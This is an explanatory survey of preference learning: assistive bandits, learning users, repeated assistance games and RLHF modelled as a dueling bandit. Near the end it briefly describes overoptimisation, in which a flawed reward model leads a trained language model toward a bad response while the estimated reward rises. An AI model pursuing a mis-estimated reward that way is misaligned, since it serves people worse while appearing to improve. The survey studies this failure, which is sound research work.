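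The model attributes all disagreement between teachers to error. Freedman and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually treat feedback as coming from a single teacher, even though annotators and researchers disagree 23 to 37 per cent of the time. The lower figure is how often annotators in one group disagreed with each other in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The higher figure is roughly how often researchers and crowdworkers disagreed in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

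These figures can't show whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because their values differ. Two people with identical utilities who each pick the better answer 87 per cent of the time will disagree on 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23 per cent, of questions. If each is right 76 per cent of the time, they will disagree on about 37 per cent. People with different values could produce the same figures without making any mistakes. Asking the same person the same question twice would help to separate mistakes from differences in values, because someone who errs at random will often contradict themselves.

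OpenAI's data provide some evidence that annotators share preferences. Reward models trained on some annotators' choices predicted those annotators' preferences 72.4 per cent of the time and other annotators' 69.6 per cent. But OpenAI had screened the people who produced its training data and given them detailed instructions, so they may have agreed with one another more than the public would.

When teachers' values differ, combining them is a separate problem, which Freedman and colleagues leave to social choice theory. An agent that assumes all teachers share the same values will mistake those in the minority for unreliable teachers. If most teachers prefer apples and one consistently prefers bananas, the best-fitting β for that person is zero, the lowest value the model allows. The agent will treat their answers as random and stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates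 of β could also correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the agent would ignore whole groups of people.

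## The assistive bandit: helping people who are still learning what they like

People often don't know what they like, unlike the teachers in a hidden-utility bandit, who make mistakes but do know what they like. Someone rearranging a desk may try several layouts before finding one that suits them, and may never try the best one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person, whose choices reflect only what they have learned so far.

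### Suggestions without rewards

In each round, the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it produced. The robot never sees the reward, so its only evidence about the human's preferences is the human's suggestions. Regret depends on the arms the robot pulls. Suggestions carry no penalty, unlike questions in the bandit alignment problem, but at the start neither the human nor the robot knows what the human likes. In the related inverse bandit problem, an observer tries to work out the rewards by watching someone else play.

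Helping would be easy if the human already knew the best arm. Suppose there are two arms whose values differ by 0.1, and the human suggests the better one nine times in ten. A robot that always pulls the most frequently suggested arm soon settles on the right one, and Chan and colleagues' bound limits its total expected regret to 0.25, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Helping a learner is at least as hard as the ordinary problem, because the robot learns about the rewards only through someone who is still exploring them.

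The robot can still help if the human most often suggests the arm that has done best so far. It pulls every arm on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser over time but never ends. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm the human has suggested most often, which lets it ignore occasional random suggestions. The scheduled pulls keep giving the human evidence about every arm, even if the human neglects to explore. The human's averages therefore approach the true values, and the best arm eventually gets the most suggestions. The scheduled pulls take up a shrinking share of the rounds, so regret is sublinear.

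### How both get stuck

Without the schedule, this robot would treat a learner as someone who already knows the arms' values. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.4, and the human knows this. Arm B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, but the human starts with a uniform prior over that probability and so estimates the arm's value at 0.5. The human always suggests the arm with the higher estimated value. The robot pulls the arm suggested most often, and follows the latest suggestion if there is a tie.

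| Round | Human's estimate of B | Human suggests | Robot pulls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | B | B | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | A | A | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | A | A | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.33 | A | A | 0.4 |

The human never sees another reward from B, so the estimate stays at 0.33. B fails on its first pull 20 per cent of the time, and the pair lose 0.4 in every later round. Expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.08 per round. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a robot of this kind can get stuck this way.

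By round 10, the robot has nine suggestions for A and one for B, but all nine suggestions for A result from the same unlucky pull of B. If the ten suggestions were independent reports from someone who names the better arm nine times in ten, the odds in favour of A would be about 43 million to one. A single scheduled pull of B would have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. If it did, the human's estimate of B would rise to 0.5, and the human would start suggesting B again.

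*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the same "vicious circle" in recommender systems. Biased recommendations give users biased experience, which biases their choices and then the next recommendations. In the paper's model, the system offers two items in each round and sees only which one the user picks. The proposed method has regret of order $T^{1/2+\gamma}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ is larger for users who learn more slowly or explore more. The regret is close to √T for an efficient learner and becomes linear if the user's estimates never converge.

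A learner's answers also take time to become trustworthy. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) consider a user who rejects an item only when experience suggests that another is clearly better. To identify the best item with an error probability of δ, the system needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations, while a system that saw the rewards would need only about log(1/δ). Reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations, compared with about one and a half times as many for a system that saw the rewards. The user's early rejections may reflect bad luck, so the system must wait until the user has accepted many items before it relies on a rejection.

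### A poor learner who is easy to help

Some people follow a simple rule called win-stay-lose-shift. They choose the same arm again if it has just given a reward of 1, and switch to another at random if it has just given 0. With two arms that give 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, someone who uses this rule chooses the better arm about 56 per cent of the time, and doesn't improve with experience. On average, they get about 0.044 less per round than if they always chose the better arm, which is only slightly better than the 0.05 they would lose by choosing at random.

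With a robot's help, the same person can do as well as the best possible bandit player. The human suggests the arm the robot just pulled if the last reward was 1, and a different arm if it was 0, so the robot can reconstruct every reward and use any bandit method. It treats each suggestion as a report on the last pull and need not follow it. A human who suggested arm 1 after a win and arm 0 after a loss would be just as helpful, although playing that way alone would make no sense.

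Chan and colleagues generalise this with mutual information. Let $j^*$ be the best arm, $h_1,\dots,h_t$ the human's suggestions so far and N the number of arms, each equally likely to be the best at the start. If the robot picks a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t), then

$$I(j^*; h_1,\dots,h_t) \ge (1-f(t))\log_2 N - 1.$$

The robot can choose reliably only if the suggestions provide enough information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 5 per cent, they must provide at least 2.8 bits. The bound is loose when there are few arms, and with two arms it is met even if the suggestions provide no information.

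The bound holds however capable the robot is. A more intelligent robot could interpret the suggestions better and choose more useful arms for the human to experience, but it could not extract information that the suggestions don't contain. It could exceed the bound only with evidence from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what similar people enjoy. The robot must also make sure that the human experiences every arm often enough to have something to report.

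### Simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested the theory with four arms and 50 rounds, averaging results over 100,000 simulated games. Each arm gave a reward of 0 or 1, with a success rate drawn from a uniform prior. For each human strategy, they trained a neural network to act as the robot. Training could use the rewards because the humans were simulated, but the trained robot's only inputs were the human's suggestions and its own pulls.

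With help, the win-stay-lose-shift human had a regret of 3.5, about half its regret alone. The best unaided strategy had a regret of 3.2. It was the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. In theory, the helped human should have matched the best strategy, and Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training.

They also measured how much information the first five suggestions gave about the best arm. This correlated at −0.82 with the combined regret of the human and robot, so more informative humans were easier to help. The comparison covered only about a dozen strategies, most of them variants of Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy play (greedy, with occasional random choices). Humans using less random variants were generally easier to help.

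In another version, the robot had to choose in each round between pulling an arm itself and letting the human pull one. The trained robot first pulled the arms evenly so that the human could gain experience with each, then watched what the human chose, and finally pulled the arm it guessed was best. A robot trained to help a fully informed human skipped the first stage, since that human had nothing to learn. The win-stay-lose-shift rule was less useful here, because the robot could see the human switch arms only by letting the human pull the new one.

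The next table shows the average change in total reward over 50 rounds when the robot has a right or wrong model of the human. "Fully informed" means the robot assumes the human knows the best arm and usually picks it.

| Human's real strategy | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes epsilon-greedy | Robot assumes fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
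| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |

When the robot assumed that a learner was an expert, the human usually ended up worse off than with no help. A roughly correct model was often good enough, and the robot that assumed epsilon-greedy play helped all four of these learners. The exception in the last column matters because researchers use the upper credible limit strategy to describe how people actually play bandit games. Real people might therefore suffer less from a wrong model than the other rows suggest, but Chan and colleagues had no human participants. The arms in their bandit problem also stay the same whatever the robot does, whereas moving a desk today changes what someone can try tomorrow.

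### What a learner's choices reveal

An observer who can't influence the learner has a harder task. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove that if a learner pulls an inferior arm n times on average, no method can guarantee an error in that arm's estimated value much below 1/(16√n). Good learners soon abandon bad arms, pulling them only about log T times in T rounds, so their behaviour reveals less about those arms than a poor learner's would. Watching a good learner for a million rounds instead of a thousand only doubles the number of times the observer sees a bad arm pulled, which lowers the limit on the error by about 30 per cent.

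Guo and colleagues can still recover the rewards, slowly, when they know which learning method the person uses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person's regret is sublinear, and shows that this isn't enough to recover the rewards. Someone who always picks the same arm has no regret if that arm is the only good one or if all the arms are equally good, and a robot can't distinguish these cases however long it watches. The robot can do nearly as well as the person by copying their last choice, but it learns only their favourite, so it can't tell which replacement they would like if the favourite became unavailable.

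An observer can learn more from a learner who becomes Boltzmann-rational, because such a person keeps choosing inferior options at rates that depend on each option's value. If the observer knows the person's reliability β, they can estimate every reward, up to a constant, from how often the person makes each choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this both for simple bandits and for problems in which actions change the situation. They acknowledge that a person would fit the model perfectly only by ending up with exact estimates of every option's value, which real people don't have.

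Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's current beliefs about the rewards instead of the true rewards. They consider learners who choose arms at random, with probabilities that depend on their reward estimates and uncertainty. If the observer knows those probabilities and how the learner forms them, the observer can use simple algebra to calculate the differences between the learner's estimates for the arms. The calculation becomes unstable once the learner almost always picks one arm, because very different beliefs then produce nearly the same behaviour.

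Recovering the human's beliefs exactly would not solve the problem in the earlier example. The human believes that B is worth 0.33, so a robot that acted on this belief would keep pulling A, even though B is worth 0.8.

### Reading preferences through a model of error

In that example, nine requests for A are overwhelming evidence that A is better if the human is an expert, but almost no evidence if the human is a greedy learner who tried B once. The robot can't tell from the requests alone which kind of human it has. Any method that infers preferences from behaviour therefore needs a model of the mistakes people make. In Chan and colleagues' inverse bandit experiment, a robot watched five pulls and assumed that the player was fully informed. For three of the five learning strategies, its beliefs about the rewards were less accurate afterwards than its prior.

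The model doesn't have to be perfect. In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and found that getting the type of bias right often helped greatly, even when its strength was wrong. Their driving simulation also shows how a bias can reveal someone's values. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they valued speed, so their behaviour revealed practically nothing about how much they valued it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and merged if they didn't.

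Even an exact model of a person's bias may not help much. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a risk-averse human and gave the robot the exact parameters of the bias. The robot could also see which type of outcome each pull produced, though not its value to the human. When the riskier arm was better, the robot's help raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance, while an unbiased player earned 100.4. When the safer arm was better, the robot's help lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2 because it removed a bias that was useful there. Koller and colleagues also treat risk aversion as an error, but a person who simply dislikes uncertainty might object to having that preference corrected.

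People may also reject something because they can't judge it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the example of a sweeping rewrite of a program that would improve the code but is too much work to check. In their model, a user accepts a proposal with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\Delta V - \rho\,g(d))}},$$

where ΔV is the improvement in value to the user, d is how far the proposal departs from the current version, g(d) is the resulting difficulty of checking it, ρ is how much that difficulty deters this user, and κ is how decisively the user responds. An assistant that leaves out the difficulty will read rejections of large changes as dislike.

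To learn ρ, the assistant sometimes has to propose things that the user will probably reject. Small changes are easy for everyone to check, so the user's answers reveal little about ρ. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the most informative proposal has only about a 17 per cent chance of acceptance. Their planner did better than simpler ones in simulations where difficulty was the main obstacle. The problem would be greater with a highly capable assistant, because more of its best proposals might be too hard for the user to check.

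### Whether the experienced reward is what a person wants

The assistive bandit measures success by the reward the human experiences, which justifies a good deal of interference. To get the pair unstuck, the robot has to pull B while the human is asking for A, and with a win-stay-lose-shift human it may ignore most requests. That seems acceptable for a desk layout, since the person can see the result and put everything back, but much less so for a medical treatment, which someone may refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with how they expect to feel afterwards.

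Enjoyment can also conflict with what a person wants on reflection. Someone who tries gambling may find it very rewarding and still wish they had never started. The model cannot represent this wish, because it gives each arm a single average reward. Such simplification is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of a sample of alignment papers rely on utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a general-purpose AI system, and proposes standards suited to the system's social role instead. For a household robot, one such standard might be to suggest an untried option and let the person decline.

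A less intrusive way to use experience is to ask people about it afterwards. *Recycling History* (Sankagiri and Etesami, 2025) describes a recommender that offers one item per round and, after the user consumes it, asks how it compares with one they consumed earlier. The comparison adds no regret because the user doesn't consume the older item again, and the method achieves regret of about √T over T rounds. The system learns from the user's considered judgement, and the user needn't predict how much they will like something they have never tried.

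The system still decides what the user gets to try. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off between making the best use of what a person knows now and giving them chances to learn, which may take longer to produce better results. A seller may not want customers to learn. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026) shows that offering goods one at a time teaches consumers the most about their own tastes, while a seller who knows their misperceptions can design bundles that never surprise them, so they keep buying without correcting their mistaken estimates. Chan and colleagues' robot has no such incentive because it shares the human's reward, but their model assumes that trying an arm reveals the human's tastes without changing them.

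## Repeated assistance games: learning to signal and to read preferences

In the assistive bandit, a suggestion names an arm, so the robot knows which one the human means. But often a person's actions have no agreed meaning at first, and the person and the robot have to settle on one as they work together. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this problem in the online assistance game, a repeated assistance game in which the human may want something different in every round.

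### A code for tea and coffee

Nature sets the whole sequence of preferences before the first of T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on θ and the two actions. Because the human knows θ, they can tell what another response would have earned, but the assistant sees only the reward for the response it gave.

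Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee each morning and can put out a red cup or a blue one. The assistant sees the cup and makes a drink, which earns 1 if it is the drink the person wants and 0 otherwise.

| What the human does | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red for tea, blue for coffee | Tea for red, coffee for blue | 1 every day |
| Red for coffee, blue for tea | Coffee for red, tea for blue | 1 every day |
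| Red for tea, blue for coffee | Coffee for red, tea for blue | 0 every day |
| Red every day | Tea every day | 1 on tea days only |

Two codes work perfectly. In the third row, each side has learned half of a good code, but the halves don't match. If both notice and switch at the same time, they fail again. The pair can also get stuck in the last row, because the human gains nothing by putting out the blue cup while the assistant ignores cups, and (if tea is the more popular drink) the assistant gains nothing by paying attention to cups that never change.

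This is a signalling game of the kind the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Players can learn a code by reinforcement. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a version in which the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls representing its possible actions, and success makes the same choice more likely next time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that earlier theory seldom established how long such learning takes and did not guarantee that the players would reach the best code.

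The two-cup game has an easy solution. The human keeps to one code, and the assistant makes at most one mistake per cup while learning it. Larger games are harder because the best code depends on which preferences come up most often. When the human's action also earns reward directly, the most useful action may not be the most informative one.

### Assistance regret

A human policy $\pi_H$ assigns an action to each preference, and an assistant policy $\pi_A$ assigns a response to each human action. Assistance regret compares what the two earned with a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

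$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward they received in round t. With α = 1, a pair that uses mismatched codes for 20 days and a perfect code afterwards has a regret of 20. A pair that is stuck on tea loses another 1 every time the person wants coffee, so its regret is linear.

The benchmark depends on how much the human can express. If the person sometimes wants cocoa but still has only two cups, no pair of policies can serve all three drinks. The best pair never serves the least popular drink, and if all three are equally popular it earns 2/3 per day. Its regret is still zero, because regret is measured against the best possible pair. An assistant that can do thousands of things for someone with ten ways of asking could therefore have no regret and still fall far short of what the person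 wants.

### How the pair learns

With $N$ preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ responses, there are $M_H^N \times M_A^{M_H}$ pairs of policies. The two-drink example has only 16 pairs, but with ten preferences, ten actions and ten responses there are $10^{20}$, too many to try one by one. The human and the assistant also learn separately, so each is trying to adapt to a partner who is also changing.

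Ananthakrishnan and colleagues begin with an imaginary planner who controls both the human and the assistant. Once the planner has chosen the assistant's policy, the human should take whichever action leads to the highest reward for each preference. The assistant's policy therefore works like a menu with one entry for each human action, and its value to the human is the value of the best entry.

Menus have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Suppose today fruit is worth 0.5 to someone, a sandwich 0.6 and soup 0.8. Adding soup to a menu of fruit raises its value by 0.3, but if the menu already has fruit and sandwiches, soup adds only 0.2. An extra item never adds more to a menu than it would to the same menu with some items removed. The planner can therefore use fast methods for submodular problems instead of searching through every menu.

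The method first solves an easier problem in which each place on the menu can hold a mixture of responses. It then draws an actual menu at random from the mixtures, which loses some value. For example, if soup has a 10 per cent share of each of ten places, it counts as fully available in the easier problem, but ten independent draws would leave it off the menu with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. With more places and proportionally smaller shares, the chance that soup is on the menu falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. The planner can guarantee this share of the best possible reward, with regret of order √T.

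In the real game, the human runs the planner's calculation and plays the human's part of the resulting plan. Every change of plan forces the assistant to learn again, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a version of the planner that changes its plan only about √T times, ignoring logarithms. They also make the random draw once and reuse it, so the menu changes only when the underlying mixtures do.

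The assistant runs a separate bandit method for each human action, such as one for the red cup and one for the blue. Each method learns which response currently gives the highest reward and can recover when the best response changes. If the best response changes p times, the assistant's regret is of order √(pT). When p is about √T, this comes to $\sqrt{T^{1/2} \cdot T} = T^{3/4}$.

### The guarantees

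Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the human and the assistant together have regret of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, against a 1 − 1/e fraction of the best joint reward. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the game and the number of rounds. The assistant can use any method that tracks a moving target at the best possible rate, and it needs to know only its own actions and rewards.

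The result describes long-run growth and guarantees little for games of ordinary length. If the unspecified constant in the bound is 1, the bound for two cups and two drinks exceeds 63 per cent of the maximum reward for about the first 260 million rounds, so a pair that earned nothing in that time would still satisfy it.

Regret falls to order √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, if the human and the assistant start with a shared code that the human can use to instruct the assistant. They agree on a random sequence of human actions that signals a change of plan, and on a dictionary that translates further sequences into assistant policies. With two cups, two drinks and a million rounds, the signal takes 40 rounds and specifying the new policy takes two more. At that length, the chance of the signal appearing by accident during ordinary play is at most one in a million.

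### The 63 per cent barrier

No efficient algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against a share larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. That equation would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, with only a small chance of error, and most computer scientists believe it is false. (Sublinear here means growing like a power of T below 1, with a factor that is polynomial in the size of the game.)

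The proof uses a problem called maximum coverage. For example, suppose an assistant can play 1,000 playlists, each of which suits some of a person's moods, but the remote control has only ten buttons. The person and the assistant have to choose the ten playlists that together suit as many moods as possible. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that for such problems it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some choice covers everything from cases where no choice covers much more than 63 per cent. An efficient learner that beat the barrier could distinguish them.

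The difficulty remains even if one planner controls both sides and knows how often each preference occurs, so poor communication isn't the cause. A more intelligent assistant would face the same worst case, though it could do better in games with helpful structure. Checking every pair of policies solves a small game exactly.

A guarantee of 63 per cent applies only to total reward, so the pair may fall short by 37 per cent indefinitely and never settle on the best code. What the guarantee rules out also depends on which outcome is scored as zero. Suppose that giving the person what they want earns 1, doing nothing earns 0.65 and causing serious harm earns 0. If the best pair always earns 1, an assistant that never does anything meets the benchmark, and so does one that gives the person what they want in 64 per cent of rounds and causes serious harm in the rest.

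### Who has to know what

The assistant in this game sees its reward after every round, whereas the agents in the bandit alignment problem and the assistive bandit never do. This makes learning a code much easier. If the assistant saw only the cups, it could never tell whether red meant tea or coffee, because the same series of red and blue cups fits both codes. It would need other evidence, such as seeing the person pour the drink away. A real system would probably have to rely on a rating or another imperfect measure of reward.

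The theorem requires more of the human, who has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. With ten actions on each side, the human must repeatedly sample from a probability distribution in 100 dimensions. The human must also know the reward for every combination of actions under the current preference, including responses the assistant has never tried. That is doubtful if the assistant can do things that people find hard to evaluate. The human must also change policy rarely for the bound of √(pT) to stay sublinear. If the human changed policy in a fixed share of the rounds, p would grow in proportion to T, and the bound would become linear.

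Preferences may change from round to round, but they can't react to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, without this restriction, regret can be linear. Take three drinks, two cups and an adversary who chooses each day's preference after seeing everything that has happened so far. The human and the assistant choose their policies independently given that history, so there is always at least one drink that they will get right with a probability of at most 1/2. The adversary picks that drink every day, and the pair earns at most half of the possible reward. In hindsight, the best fixed pair would have given up only on the least frequent drink and earned at least 2/3, so regret is at least T/6. With more preferences than human actions, and at least two human actions, the general lower bound is

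$$\frac{M_H - 1}{2M_H + 2}\,T.$$

With nine human actions, this is 0.4 per round. The theorem uses the full benchmark (α = 1). The argument fails for three drinks against the 63 per cent benchmark, because 63 per cent of 2/3 is less than 1/2. It works with five preferences and four human actions, where the benchmark is about 0.506, just above 1/2.

Real preferences aren't usually adversarial. Someone who grows fonder of tea after the assistant serves it for a month is reacting to the assistant but not trying to defeat it, and the theorem doesn't rule out good guarantees for such milder reactions. But regret is a strange measure in these cases. It compares the assistant's policy with others on the same preferences, even though other policies might have led to different preferences, and it doesn't penalise an assistant for changing what people want.

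### Working out a code by reasoning

Sometimes the players can infer a code without any trial and error. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

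A literal-minded robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone building the tall shape alone might start with either block, so a block at the side is only weak evidence for the wide shape. It raises the robot's probability for the wide shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b = 0.2, that is 1/3, and the robot puts its own block on top. If the person starts with a block on top, the robot takes that as proof that they want the tall shape. So whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the wide shape.

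A "pragmatic" robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape could have shown this without penalty by putting a block on top. It therefore takes a side block to mean the wide shape, and a person who reasons the same way can get either shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this method finds an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The method would not help with the cups, because neither colour has a natural connection with tea.

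The pragmatic robot does worse if the person isn't signalling deliberately. Suppose people want the wide shape 20 per cent of the time, and those who want the tall shape start with either block at random. The literal robot then earns 1.6 on average and the pragmatic one 1.2, although the pragmatic robot would earn the full 2 with a person who did signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot is still easier to correct, because its user always has some way to get the result they want.

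### Solvers that work in practice

The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to build houses in Minecraft has no such theoretical guarantee, but it has worked with real people. It differs from the online assistance game in several ways. The goal stays the same for a whole house, which can take up to 1,500 steps. During training, a simulator that knows the goal gives a reward of 1 for each correct change to the building and −1 for each wrong one. After training, the assistant sees no rewards and infers the goal from what the person does.

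Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour with the recordings to choose one for training assistants. Models that assumed people were nearly optimal completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. Assistants trained with those models also did worst. The best model combined imitation of the recordings with some planning, and completed 26 per cent in three minutes.

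Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with one trained to imitate an expert helper, a method that resembles an early stage of language-model training. Sixteen participants each built a house alone and with each of three assistants, and rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by the assistant | Rating by real people |
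|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. Nobody had given that action a meaning in advance, so the assistant had learned what it meant from simulated people and could apply that to real ones.

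A Minecraft house is still an easy goal to represent because it is a grid of blocks. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, then rules out dairy. No one could list all such goals in advance, and they change during the conversation.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt assistance games to this setting. Their assistant uses a language model to propose several descriptions of what the user might want and to score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to possible questions and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences, compared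 with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, because a correction also provides information.

The method looks only one question ahead, and language models simulated the users in these tests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the risk that assistants trained against such simulators may adapt to the narrow range of conversations a simulator produces and then do poorly with real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reduced a related problem by giving their assistant a different user model from the one used in the test. The assistant also performed fairly well with a deliberately inattentive simulated user, but they have not yet tested it with real users.

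## Learning from comparisons: language-model training as a bandit

To learn what people want, most language models use a simpler signal than the Minecraft and cooking assistants do. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to train a model whose responses people like more.

Theorists often model RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about the situation before it picks an arm. In a dueling bandit, it picks two arms and learns only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) combined the two. One motivation was web search, where users' choices between two rankings are more reliable than absolute scores. In RLHF, the prompt is the context and each possible response is an arm. The model writes a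 response one word or word fragment at a time, but the response counts as a single arm because the rater judges it as a whole.

This setting leaves out two difficulties of the bandit alignment problem. The agent has no φ to learn, since the outcome of choosing a response is the response itself. Every round of training also includes a question, so the agent decides only which two responses the person will compare, not whether to ask.

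### From choices to a trained model

The usual model of the rater comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The rater prefers response a to response b with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$, where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two responses. This is the formula for Boltzmann-rational teachers, with the reliability β absorbed into the scale of the rewards. Developers fit a reward model by finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them the same.

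They then train the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. With π for the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and λ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(a)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

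For example, a child asks why the sky is blue. The starting model gives a textbook answer 70 per cent of the time, a simple one 29 per cent and a vivid comparison 1 per cent. The three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 respectively. A rater prefers the simple answer to the textbook one 73 per cent of the time, and the comparison to the simple answer 88 per cent.

| Penalty λ | Textbook | Simple | Comparison | Average reward |
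|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 |

A small penalty gives the best result here, but only because the rewards in the example are correct.

### When the comparisons are fixed in advance

In offline training, developers collect all the comparisons first, usually between responses from the starting model. If they collect 100 pairs for the child's question, about two will contain a response with the vivid comparison, and there is a 13 per cent chance that none will. If none does, the reward model has to estimate the value of such a response without direct data.

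A wrong reward estimate can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the rare response is bad, with a true reward of −1, and appears in only one pair, against the textbook answer. It has a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the rewards that best fit the data rank it above every other response. With a fitted reward of 3 and a penalty of 0.25, the trained model would give this bad response 99 per cent of the time. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the estimated reward keeps rising during training while the real quality falls.

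*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. If a policy always gives a response that originally had a probability of 1 in 100, its KL divergence from the original policy is ln 100, or 4.6. If the original probability was 1 in 10,000, the divergence only doubles, although the data contain a hundredth as many examples of that response. Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows about a hundredfold in the same case. This is a form of pessimism, in which the agent treats a poorly tested response as worse than it looks.

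They also quote a guarantee for an earlier pessimistic method by Banghua Zhu and others. With n comparisons, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of any other policy π\* by at most about

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\text{poly}(C, d)}{n}}.$$

J is the average reward without the penalty, and C is the largest ratio between the probability that π\* gives a response and the probability that the starting model does. The result assumes Bradley–Terry raters and policies that depend linearly on d known features of the text, which real language models don't satisfy. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for general policies. Four times as many comparisons halve the shortfall. But C is 100 for a policy that always gives the vivid comparison, and would be a million if the starting model gave it once in a million responses, so the guarantee is strong only for policies that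 the data cover.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that methods learning directly from a fixed set of pairs need data that cover every possible policy. Methods that also sample fresh responses from the model during training can control how far it moves from the starting model, and need coverage only near that starting model.

### Asking about new responses

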